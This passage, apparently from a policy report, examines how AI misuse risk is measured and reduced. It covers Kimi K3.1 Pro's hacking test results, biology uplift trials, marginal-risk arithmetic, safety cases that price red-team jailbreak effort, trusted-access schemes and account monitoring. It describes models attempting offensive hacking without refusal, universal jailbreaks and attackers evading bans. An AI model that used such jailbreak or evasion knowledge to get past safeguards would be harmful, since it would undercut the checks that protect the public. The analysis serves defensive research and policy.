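| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Removing the material raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3 remained. Moonshot hasn't published the test, so outsiders can't check the scores or whether the tasks resemble real attacks.

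Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), but it didn't promise that K3.1 Pro would be harmless. In support of this aim, it said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The weakness of this argument about marginal risk is that a closed model comes with classifiers and account monitoring, so attackers can't use its full ability as freely as they can use downloaded weights.

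On 8 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first independent results since the weights appeared, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is a model from June 2026 that Anthropic offers only under tight restrictions. AISI had both models attack simulated company networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the full attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither broke into the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had.

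There were too few attempts to show which model is better. The networks also had no staff defending them, so the institute warns that success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. Still, a model from which the developer had removed hacking material performed about as well as one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and each successful attack cost about $42.

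The institute's results are consistent with Moonshot's principle taken literally, because OpenAI's closed models were more capable. But anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi, whereas few people could use Mythos 5. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Under Moonshot's principle, a developer could keep releasing increasingly dangerous models indefinitely, as long as another developer's closed model was more capable.

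Kimi also refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, so the testers didn't need a jailbreak. The older Kimi K3 behaved similarly in July, when British and American government testers examined it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. Its skill was more limited then, and it failed to take control in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average.

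Because the institute tested K3.1 Pro without modifying it, the results don't show whether retraining would restore the skill that Moonshot removed. The build that kept the security material shows that the model can learn that skill. An attacker could collect suitable exercises fairly easily, since many software flaws are public and a computer can check whether an attack works. But retraining 2.8 trillion parameters would require far more hardware than any of the experiments on small models, which rules out most amateurs.

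### Why biology is easier to separate than hacking

Filtering works best when a dangerous skill depends on facts that appear in few documents and that other skills don't need. Parts of biology fit this description. A model can write good English, solve equations and explain photosynthesis without having read about ways to make a virus more infectious. O'Brien and colleagues discarded less than a tenth of their documents and found no damage to unrelated abilities.

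Leaving out a capability weakens related abilities more than unrelated ones. In the experiment by Glarou and Jaggi, the largest suppressed model's performance fell much more on biology questions than on general ones, though less than on medical ones. A filter for dangerous virology would probably also reduce a model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

Less of the knowledge used in hacking is specific to hacking, so there is less to remove. Someone who understands how a program manages memory already knows much of what is needed to attack it, and programmers need the same understanding to write reliable software. This overlap complicated the method in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which marks dangerous sentences in the training data with a special token instead of deleting them. General text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities when the method was applied to biology, but for cybersecurity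 the researchers had to add thousands of documents on harmless security topics. Without them, the model tended to refuse those topics too, because they are so similar to the dangerous material.

Kimi's score of 81% fits this explanation, but it could also be that Moonshot's filter missed a lot of material. Another possible reason is the model's starting point. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. A fairer test of filtering would remove the security material from the start of training, but few organisations could afford that just to run a test.

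### What defenders and researchers lose

A model that is worse at attacking software is probably also worse at helping defenders find flaws. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help more organisations secure their programs, including old programs that receive little attention. Its test measured only successful attacks, so how much help defenders lost is unknown. A cut deep enough to stop criminals might have made Kimi nearly useless for security work.

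The loss is easier to limit in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use text in its prompt can be an advantage in this case. The provider could connect the model to a library of dual-use research for trusted scientists only. The provider would again have to decide whom to trust, but it can check identities outside the model.

A safeguard that makes an open-weight model harder to tamper with also makes it harder to adapt for legitimate uses. A hospital that wanted to teach medicine to one of Glarou and Jaggi's models would face the same extra work as an attacker. A virologist could restore the protein models' missing ability for less than $80. That would help vaccine research, but it also means the safeguard would do little to delay a competent attacker.

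Research on the safeguards also suffers. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study them, but Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, filtered data and retraining code because these could help someone undo the protection. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the dangerous data itself, since their models needed examples from a viral family to model its proteins well. However, most of the relevant protein data is already public.

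## How should the risk of misuse be measured?

None of the safeguards described so far rules out misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise testers to stop asking whether a model can be misused, since the answer is always yes. It is more useful to ask how much releasing a particular model, in a particular form, adds to the harm that people would do without it. To answer that, an analyst has to estimate the harm and choose what to compare it with.

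### The parts of the risk

For one kind of attacker and one kind of harm, the expected loss per year is

*R* = *a* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ × *D*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, each *p* is the chance of completing a step after completing the earlier ones, and *D* is the average loss when an attempt succeeds. Existing defences are already part of these numbers. A DNA supplier that screens its orders lowers the chance of obtaining materials, and a stock of vaccines lowers *D*. Uplift is the amount by which a model raises a person's chance of completing a step, or the whole task.

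Suppose an attack has four steps. Attackers produce a workable plan 50% of the time, obtain the materials 20% of the time, make the weapon 20% of the time and deliver it 50% of the time. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of 1%. A model that makes planning certain to succeed doubles the overall rate to 2%, which is the highest rate that help with planning alone can produce. A model that raises the chance of making the weapon from 20% to 22% increases the overall rate from 1% to 1.1%.

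A model can also increase *a*, because people may try something that once looked too difficult. This matters most for crimes such as phishing, where each attempt costs almost nothing and each loss is fairly small. For a pandemic, *a* is very small and *D* is very large, so the estimate depends on two numbers that nobody can observe directly.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a way of estimating marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Their framework, written for open-weight models, asks the analyst to:

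1. name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. describe the risk that exists without open-weight models;
3. describe the existing defences;
4. look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They then worked through two cases themselves and reached opposite conclusions.

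| | Automated search for software flaws | Altered intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without open-weight models | Attackers had used automated tools for years | People used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| Existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, fix flaws early and pay outsiders to report them | Online platforms can remove images, but anyone can run the software at home |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open-weight models | Vast numbers of images, several documented cases of harm, and easy targeting of particular people |
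| New defences | Models also help defenders | Nobody can recall the models, though platforms can act against those who share the images |
| Marginal risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The judgement about images has lasted because the models people used then are still in circulation, but the judgement about software flaws has not. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the latter assumed defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. By December 2026 anyone with enough hardware could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

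That is enough to reject the judgment that the marginal risk is low, but not to establish how high it now is. Tests of a model's skill don't show what criminals have done with it, and defenders can use Kimi too. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues doubted that the provider of a closed model could reliably separate malicious searches for flaws from legitimate ones, and Anthropic's classifiers had the same difficulty two years later.

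The framework's designers also acknowledge that it doesn't compare the risks of a release with the benefits, and that it can't cover kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

### Baselines that creep

A comparison with existing models can hide a large increase in risk. If attackers succeed in 1% of attempts without AI, and each of five successive models adds 0.1 percentage points, the success rate rises by half, to 1.5%, even though each model adds little compared with the one before it.

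| | Success rate | Increase over the previous row | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | | |
| Model 1 | 1.1% | 10.0% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 1.2% | 9.1% | 20% |
| Model 3 | 1.3% | 8.3% | 30% |
| Model 4 | 1.4% | 7.7% | 40% |
| Model 5 | 1.5% | 7.1% | 50% |

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 attempts at misuse succeed, and each of five successive models adds one more success. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds little to the last one, and the reported percentage increase even shrinks with each release. Yet 15 attempts now succeed instead of 10. Nobody decided to accept that 50% increase, because each decision covered only a fifth of it. The same objection applies to Moonshot's principle of staying behind the best closed models.

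A defender of marginal risk can reply that the small number is the right one for deciding whether to release the fifth model. If the first four are open-weight, withholding the fifth leaves the success rate at 1.4% rather than returning it to 1%. This reply is correct when the earlier models can't be withdrawn, but a provider can withdraw a closed model. If model 4 is closed, its developer is choosing to keep it on sale and shouldn't count the resulting risk as part of the background.

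Another reply is to fix the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with other baselines, including hypothetical ones, and Anthropic's safety levels, as of 2024, compared a model with sources other than AI. A regulator could set a cap of, say, 0.3 points above the rate without AI. But the regulator would then reject model 4 for adding exactly as much to the rate as model 1 did, so a cap favors developers who release first.

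The baseline can also fall. If defenders reduced every attacker's chances by a tenth between releases, the success rate would stay close to 1%. An estimate made at release can therefore become too high or too low. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm will follow, partly because users can later weaken the model's protections by retraining it. It proposes specifying in advance which events should trigger a new evaluation.

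The two comparisons are useful for different decisions. The increase in risk over the last model shows what withholding the next one would achieve, while the increase over no AI shows how much stronger society's defences need to be. A developer that publishes only the increase over the last model doesn't warn the public how much risk AI has added in total.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Both comparisons require success rates, which testers used to infer mainly from exams. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists by early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such exams are becoming too easy for the models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful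 information. Exams also measure what a model knows rather than what a person can do with its help.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a related complaint about an OpenAI study of biological threats. The study rightly compared people using a model with people using the internet, but tested only how well they found information and left out the practical work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory biology. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received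 goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. They model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless research virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance easily explains. More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this too could be chance. People with AI also got further on average, and they had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

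This null result is good evidence against a very large effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a gain of 15 points. By a standard approximation, the trial's results are compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 6.

The trial is much weaker evidence against a large relative effect. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and in the formula for *R* a doubling at any step doubles the expected loss. Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately, so the trial can't show whether anyone could have carried out a whole project alone. It also didn't cover experts or later models.

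### Why the models didn't help more

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire only by practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If it is right, better models might not make much difference.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, which only required reading sequences. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them finished the task, so laboratory skill looked like the obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used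 both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the null result may be weak evidence about current models. Practical skill still matters, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, but it may be less of a barrier than it seemed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

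Repeating the trial with newer models would help settle this. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. One of its authors, writing for METR, proposes a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. The author notes that the proposal works only if a developer can reverse a release, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a closed model. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to end before the release.

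### Trials on computers and on paper

Other trials have found more uplift on work that doesn't require a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. The trial was small, with 10 people on the written problems and 47 on the programming ones.

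The results of the two trials are compatible because the trials measured different steps. In the four-step example, making the plan four times better would at most double the overall success rate, because planning already succeeds half the time. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

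In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of weapon in one trial. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the trial on a model Amazon had not yet released. Some of the 527 non-experts wrote an attack plan with the model from the start, some wrote one using only a search engine, and some wrote one using only a search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

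Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, and by more than chance would explain, for both new and revised plans. Only radiological weapons met this standard. Yet experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in all four fields, including in 69% of the rated cases for chemical weapons. A test of the model's outputs alone would have flagged all four fields, although in three of them the plans were not materially better than what people could write with a search engine.

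Amazon then trained the model against the radiological requests, updated its filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

Uplift still has to be translated into risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found fivefold uplift. It makes sense for risk to rise less than uplift if novices with AI would account for only part of the danger.

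All three trials used a comparison group without AI, so they measured the total effect of AI and avoided the creeping baseline. But this design doesn't measure what a developer's new model adds to its last one. A third group using the previous model would measure that, and METR's account suggests it need not cost much more, because most of a trial's costs are fixed.

### From the effort of an attack to expected harm

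Uplift trials often leave out the safeguards, and red-team tests usually measure the safeguards without estimating the harm. A safety case can connect the two kinds of test. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Shah and colleagues distinguish safety cases based on a model's inability to do something dangerous from those based on measures that stop people from using a dangerous ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second kind for a closed model.

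The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice attacker would need to ask. Paid attackers try to get them answered, and the developer records how much time they spend for each request fulfilled. Bans would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells attackers when they would have been banned and adds the time it takes to open a new account. The developer needs a curve that relates hours spent to help obtained, so a record of hours without a jailbreak, like those from Anthropic's classifier tests, is not enough.

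The rest of the calculation estimates how many attackers would give up. Let *f*(*t*) be the distribution of the time *t* that attackers are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by making the same progress take longer. If an attacker can get *Q* requests answered per week without safeguards, *r* answers take *r*/*Q* weeks. With safeguards, they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time the red team measured. The developer calculates *R* with the protected assistant and subtracts *R* without any assistant. The difference must be below a set limit.

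As a simplified example, suppose an attacker needs 200 answers from an assistant, which take 10 weeks to get without safeguards and 25 weeks with them. Of all attackers, 40% would persist for 10 weeks, but only 5% would persist for 25. Those who get all the answers succeed 3% of the time, and the others succeed 1% of the time. There are 50 attempts per year, and each success does $1 billion of damage.

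| | Attackers who get all the answers | Average success rate | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1.0% | $500 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 40% | 1.8% | $900 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 5% | 1.1% | $550 million |

The safeguards remove seven-eighths of the added harm, but a determined attacker can defeat them. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, *E*(*r*) falls to almost nothing and the risk rises towards the level in the middle row. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit after such a jailbreak appears, because an attack takes a long time to prepare. This gives the developer time to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

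The argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few answers or a few days, which excludes much of hacking. It also relies on the developer's power to change the product, which the developer of an open-weight model loses at release. The red team's list of requests has to include the harmless-looking ones that an attacker could use for decomposition, since these get past the safeguards immediately.

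Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Red teams can measure *E*(*r*), but experts have to guess the number of attackers and their patience. In the example, if 20% of attackers rather than 5% would persist for 25 weeks, the added harm rises from $50 million to $200 million. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advised the US standards agency NIST against deciding on releases by comparing such estimates with a risk threshold, and suggested that thresholds could also be based on what a model can do and how well it is protected. Their advice seems wise while the estimates are this rough, though the calculation still helps show which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

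### What red teams are for

If red teams can't establish that misuse is impossible, they can still provide early warning, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Testers should build the best attack they can with current models, for example by automating a hacking operation from the first phishing email to the theft of data, so that defenders know what attacks to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead this work because developers have little reason to discover that a model is good at hacking if they can't fix the problem and would have to admit releasing the model anyway. Developers have more reason to look for dangerous answers that they can train away.

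Government testing now often follows this advice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses each new model to attack simulated networks, which measures what an attacker could do with it. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes another test, which AISI built with the nonprofit SecureBio. Some developers withhold biological design tools to prevent misuse, and the test measures whether AI agents can recreate such tools from published information. If they can, restricting access will protect less than its supporters expect. AISI shares its findings with AI companies and allied governments.

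Developers have only partly adopted the advice. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes exploratory tests that measure much more than refusals. In one, the model tries to predict the results of 21 unpublished biology experiments. Another measures whether it can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI designed both. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, provided a third test, in which the model carries out simulated laboratory work. Outsiders therefore contribute to the testing but do not lead it.

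Amazon's trial partly supports the worry about incentives. The company looked for uplift, found some and published the result, which is more than Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected. But Amazon removed the problem through training before release, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a developer to do a good job in such a case. A danger that the developer could not remove this way would be a harder test.

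Outside testers have interests too, and Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2024 that a small number of funders had paid for much of the research on biological risk. The laboratory trial received money from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board and was consulted on the design but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues limited the scope for influence by registering their main measure of success before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI.

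An early warning is useful only if someone can act on it in time. METR points out that classifiers for dangerous biology probably took teams of engineers months to build, so developers need to start building such safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary.

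## What can be done around and beyond the model?

A company that offers a model over the internet can check who its users are, follow what each account does over months, and ban people who break the rules. Outside the company, email services, DNA suppliers and software maintainers can stop an attack that a model has already helped someone prepare. All of them have information that the model lacks, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor wanted them to provide the main defences against misuse.

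### The same question, different answers

Vaccine researchers need to know which features of a virus human antibodies recognise. So does someone who wants to alter a virus to escape those antibodies. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, uses this example to argue that a provider should answer such a question for some users and not for others. The proposal has three steps:

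1. The provider defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes what proof of identity or employment each one requires.
2. A classifier determines whether the model's answer falls into one of these categories.
3. If it does, the system checks the user's credentials. It then either lets the model continue or stops it and explains which credential is missing.

Most requests would need no credentials, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests whoever made them. For requests involving advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity, an outside firm would confirm that the user works for a recognised institution. When the classifier's result is uncertain, the model would finish its answer and the provider would review the exchange later.

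Requiring a credential for certain subjects makes classification easier, because the classifier has to recognise a subject rather than an intention. The evidence about the user comes from an employer instead of the prompt, so an attacker can't supply it by inventing a research project. But the scheme helps only with subjects that most people can do without. It wouldn't prevent someone from generating a phishing email, because that counts as everyday writing and would need no credential.

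Suppose 10,000 people want help with advanced virology and one of them is malicious. Refusing them all turns away 9,999 honest people to stop one attacker. A credential check that passes 95% of honest applicants and 2% of malicious ones would turn away about 500 honest people, a twentieth as many, and still have a 98% chance of stopping the attacker.

Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. During training, only a small module would learn from the virology texts, and the model would switch it on whenever a task required that knowledge. Switching it on would trigger the credential check. This would avoid the problem that Ball and colleagues identified, in which a filter is too weak to interpret text that the model can interpret. Wybitul presents the idea as theoretical, and nobody had tested it in a large language model. Someone who had the weights could also run the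 model without the check.

### Trusted access in 2026

AI companies began to run schemes of this kind the following year. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), users face fewer obstacles in security work if they send a photo of a government ID, which the firm Persona processes. In April OpenAI began extending the scheme to thousands of people and hundreds of security teams. The most thoroughly vetted users could get a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled programs.

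OpenAI's reasoning is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. The company writes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets to use the most sensitive abilities.

Anthropic offers one model in two versions, which have the same weights but different safeguards. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that anyone can use Fable 5.1, while only vetted users can have Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for security work and the life sciences. The public version may look for flaws in software but may not develop ways to exploit them. Because the weights are the same, the difference in how safe the two versions are to release must come from the safeguards around the model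 and from who can use it.

Some work stays off limits even for vetted users. According to the security company Cycode, which joined Anthropic's scheme, Anthropic blocks ransomware and mass data theft without exception, but verified users can unlock activities that also have a clear defensive purpose.

In October 2026 Anthropic divided its scheme into three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. According to its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers the applicant's work and security, whether it can verify the applicant's identity, and the risk that someone could divert the access or a government could compel it. Anthropic reviews every application for the highest level together with the US government.

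Because attackers can steal credentials, Anthropic has given members at the Defense level until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which are passwords for programs. Security firms that are members also need separate approval to run the model on a customer's systems, and the customer may receive a finished report but may not give the model instructions. Otherwise, an approved firm could pass its access on to people Anthropic has never checked.

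Biology schemes are stricter about who may apply. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission. They must also assign someone to watch for insiders who abuse the access, and report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. These conditions address a weakness in Wybitul's proposal. A malicious virologist at a good university would pass its credential check, because a credential shows where a person works but not what the person intends.

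Providers can also use what they know about an account to make a model more cautious, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to respond to this information, so the behaviour is in the weights but depends on information from outside them.

### Judging an account instead of a request

A provider that reviews an account's history has much more evidence than a model that has to respond to one message. Suppose a malicious user is Λ times as likely as an honest one to send a certain kind of request. If the requests are independent evidence, then after *n* of them

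odds that the user is malicious = initial odds × Λⁿ.

If the initial odds are 1 to 10,000 and Λ is 2, the odds after one such request are still only 1 to 5,000, so a refusal would almost certainly be a mistake. After 14 requests, the odds are about 1.6 to 1, and after 20 they are about 105 to 1. Wolf and colleagues used the same arithmetic to show how a prompt can bring out bad behaviour sentence by sentence, but here it helps the defender.

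The calculation fails when the requests have a common innocent explanation. A virologist may send 20 questions about viruses in a morning, and because her job explains them all, the twentieth adds almost no evidence of misuse. The calculation also requires the provider to know that the 20 requests came from one person, which is difficult when attackers split their work among accounts.

Reviewers can also wait for evidence from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. OpenAI started investigating after WhatsApp sent it a tip that would not have been available to any filter on ChatGPT's answers. It later shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

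### The lock and the alarm

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that detection matters more than prevention. He quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that alarms, not locks, keep burglars out of houses. An attacker needs to get past refusals only once but has to avoid detection on every request.

If a model's refusals fail 5% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one answer. If a monitor flags only 5% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 of them has the same chance of being flagged at least once. A safeguard that works one time in 20 would therefore be hopeless for blocking requests but quite good for detecting misuse, at least against attackers who need many answers. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and a disguise that gets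 past the monitor once may get past it every time.

False alarms also do less damage than false refusals, so a provider can make an alarm more sensitive. In the earlier example of a million emails, a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would refuse 9,999 honest requests. If the provider sent those requests for review instead, the users would notice nothing, but reviewers would spend about 830 hours on them at five minutes each.

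Barak also argues that a serious attacker doesn't give up when a model refuses. The attacker may turn to other people, published information or another model, so someone has to stop him as well as refuse to help. Reporting to the authorities is therefore an important part of detection. Such reporting is well established for sexual images of children. Anthropic uses classifiers, checks the images users upload against digital fingerprints of known material, and reports what it detects.

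### Bans and their results

Providers now enforce their rules on a large scale. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Their owners filed 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 succeeded. The company banned another 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its August report (Anthropic, 2025). *Public Data. Public Sources*, No AI Lockout's collection of companies' own disclosures, lists 1.45 million Anthropic bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals for the second half of 2025.

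About one ban in 800 ended in a successful appeal in the two periods with complete figures. The bans may have been accurate, but more than 96% of those banned never appealed, and an honest user with a free account may have just opened another. The ban totals cover every kind of rule-breaking, so they don't show how many dangerous people Anthropic stopped.

OpenAI publishes case studies as well as totals. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company broke up and reported more than 40 networks of abusers between February 2024 and October 2025. The networks included scammers, hackers, covert propagandists and authoritarian governments trying to control their populations. OpenAI found that they mostly used AI to do familiar things faster and that its models had not given them new means of attack, but this finding predates the much stronger hacking models of 2026.

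The same case studies show the limits of a ban. OpenAI describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that abusers seldom keep to one platform and may use different models at different stages. Closing an account therefore delays an operation and helps the provider learn what to look for next, but it may not end the operation.

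### What monitoring costs

Detection often comes after some of the damage. In the espionage campaign of 2025, the attackers broke into several organisations before Anthropic closed their accounts. A fraudster whose account stays open for a week may send thousands of emails. Detection is most useful against projects that take months, such as making a biological weapon, because the provider and the police have time to act before anyone is hurt.

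Monitoring also means keeping records of what people ask. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses and finances, and a company that stores these conversations may leak them or have to hand them over. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) notes that a court ordered OpenAI to disclose more than 20 million chat logs in its legal dispute with the New York Times. Barak worries more about governments, which could use such records to watch and control a population.

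Some business customers insist that a provider store none of their data. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit these customers' access to its less restricted security models, because it can't monitor data it doesn't store. Anthropic has worked with more than 100 customers to design a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated checks still look for misuse, but the data stays in cloud storage the customer controls, and by default the customer's staff do any human review.

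This should work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, since the company wants to catch them too. It would work less well if the company itself were the abuser, because its own employees would be reviewing the warnings. Preventing misuse would then depend more on vetting customers. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5.1 without having their data stored.

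### Stopping the harm where it lands

Defences outside the AI industry do not depend on knowing which model the attacker used. An email service can check who really sent a message and examine the page it links to. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a phishing email, the text the model is asked to write looks innocent, but a filter that follows the link may find evidence of phishing.

Another defence makes the stolen information useless. Some newer login methods tie the user's credential to the real website's address, so a fake page receives nothing a thief can use, even if a phishing email completely fools the user. In the policy proposals of its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) wants governments to speed up the adoption of these methods everywhere.

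Fraud by telephone and video is harder to stop, because people identify each other by face and voice and AI can now imitate both. Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after a deepfake of her daughter claimed to be in legal trouble. Telephone networks can verify some callers' numbers, and digital driving licences could prove who is speaking, though few people use them. Rescorla doesn't expect a complete solution, because scammers already succeeded without AI by making people panic.

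For biological weapons, the obvious place for a defence outside the model is the supply of DNA. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Anthropic wants the law to require this of companies that sell DNA and of companies that make benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory print its own DNA without placing an order that a supplier could refuse.

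Screening can fail in two ways. An attacker can choose where to buy, so if nine in ten suppliers screen their orders, he only needs to find one that doesn't. Screening also relies on knowing what to look for, and Rescorla warns that AI might help design variants of known toxins or pathogens that are harder to detect. The provider's safeguards and the supplier's screening therefore support each other to some extent, since a model that refuses to redesign a toxin keeps the supplier's list useful for longer.

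If an attack still happens, society can limit the damage. Anthropic's proposals include disease monitoring that can detect an unknown pathogen, reusable respirators for essential workers, cleaner indoor air and factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine. In the formula for expected harm, these measures lower *D*, the loss when an attempt succeeds. They would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are useful even if nobody misuses a model.

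### The patching backlog

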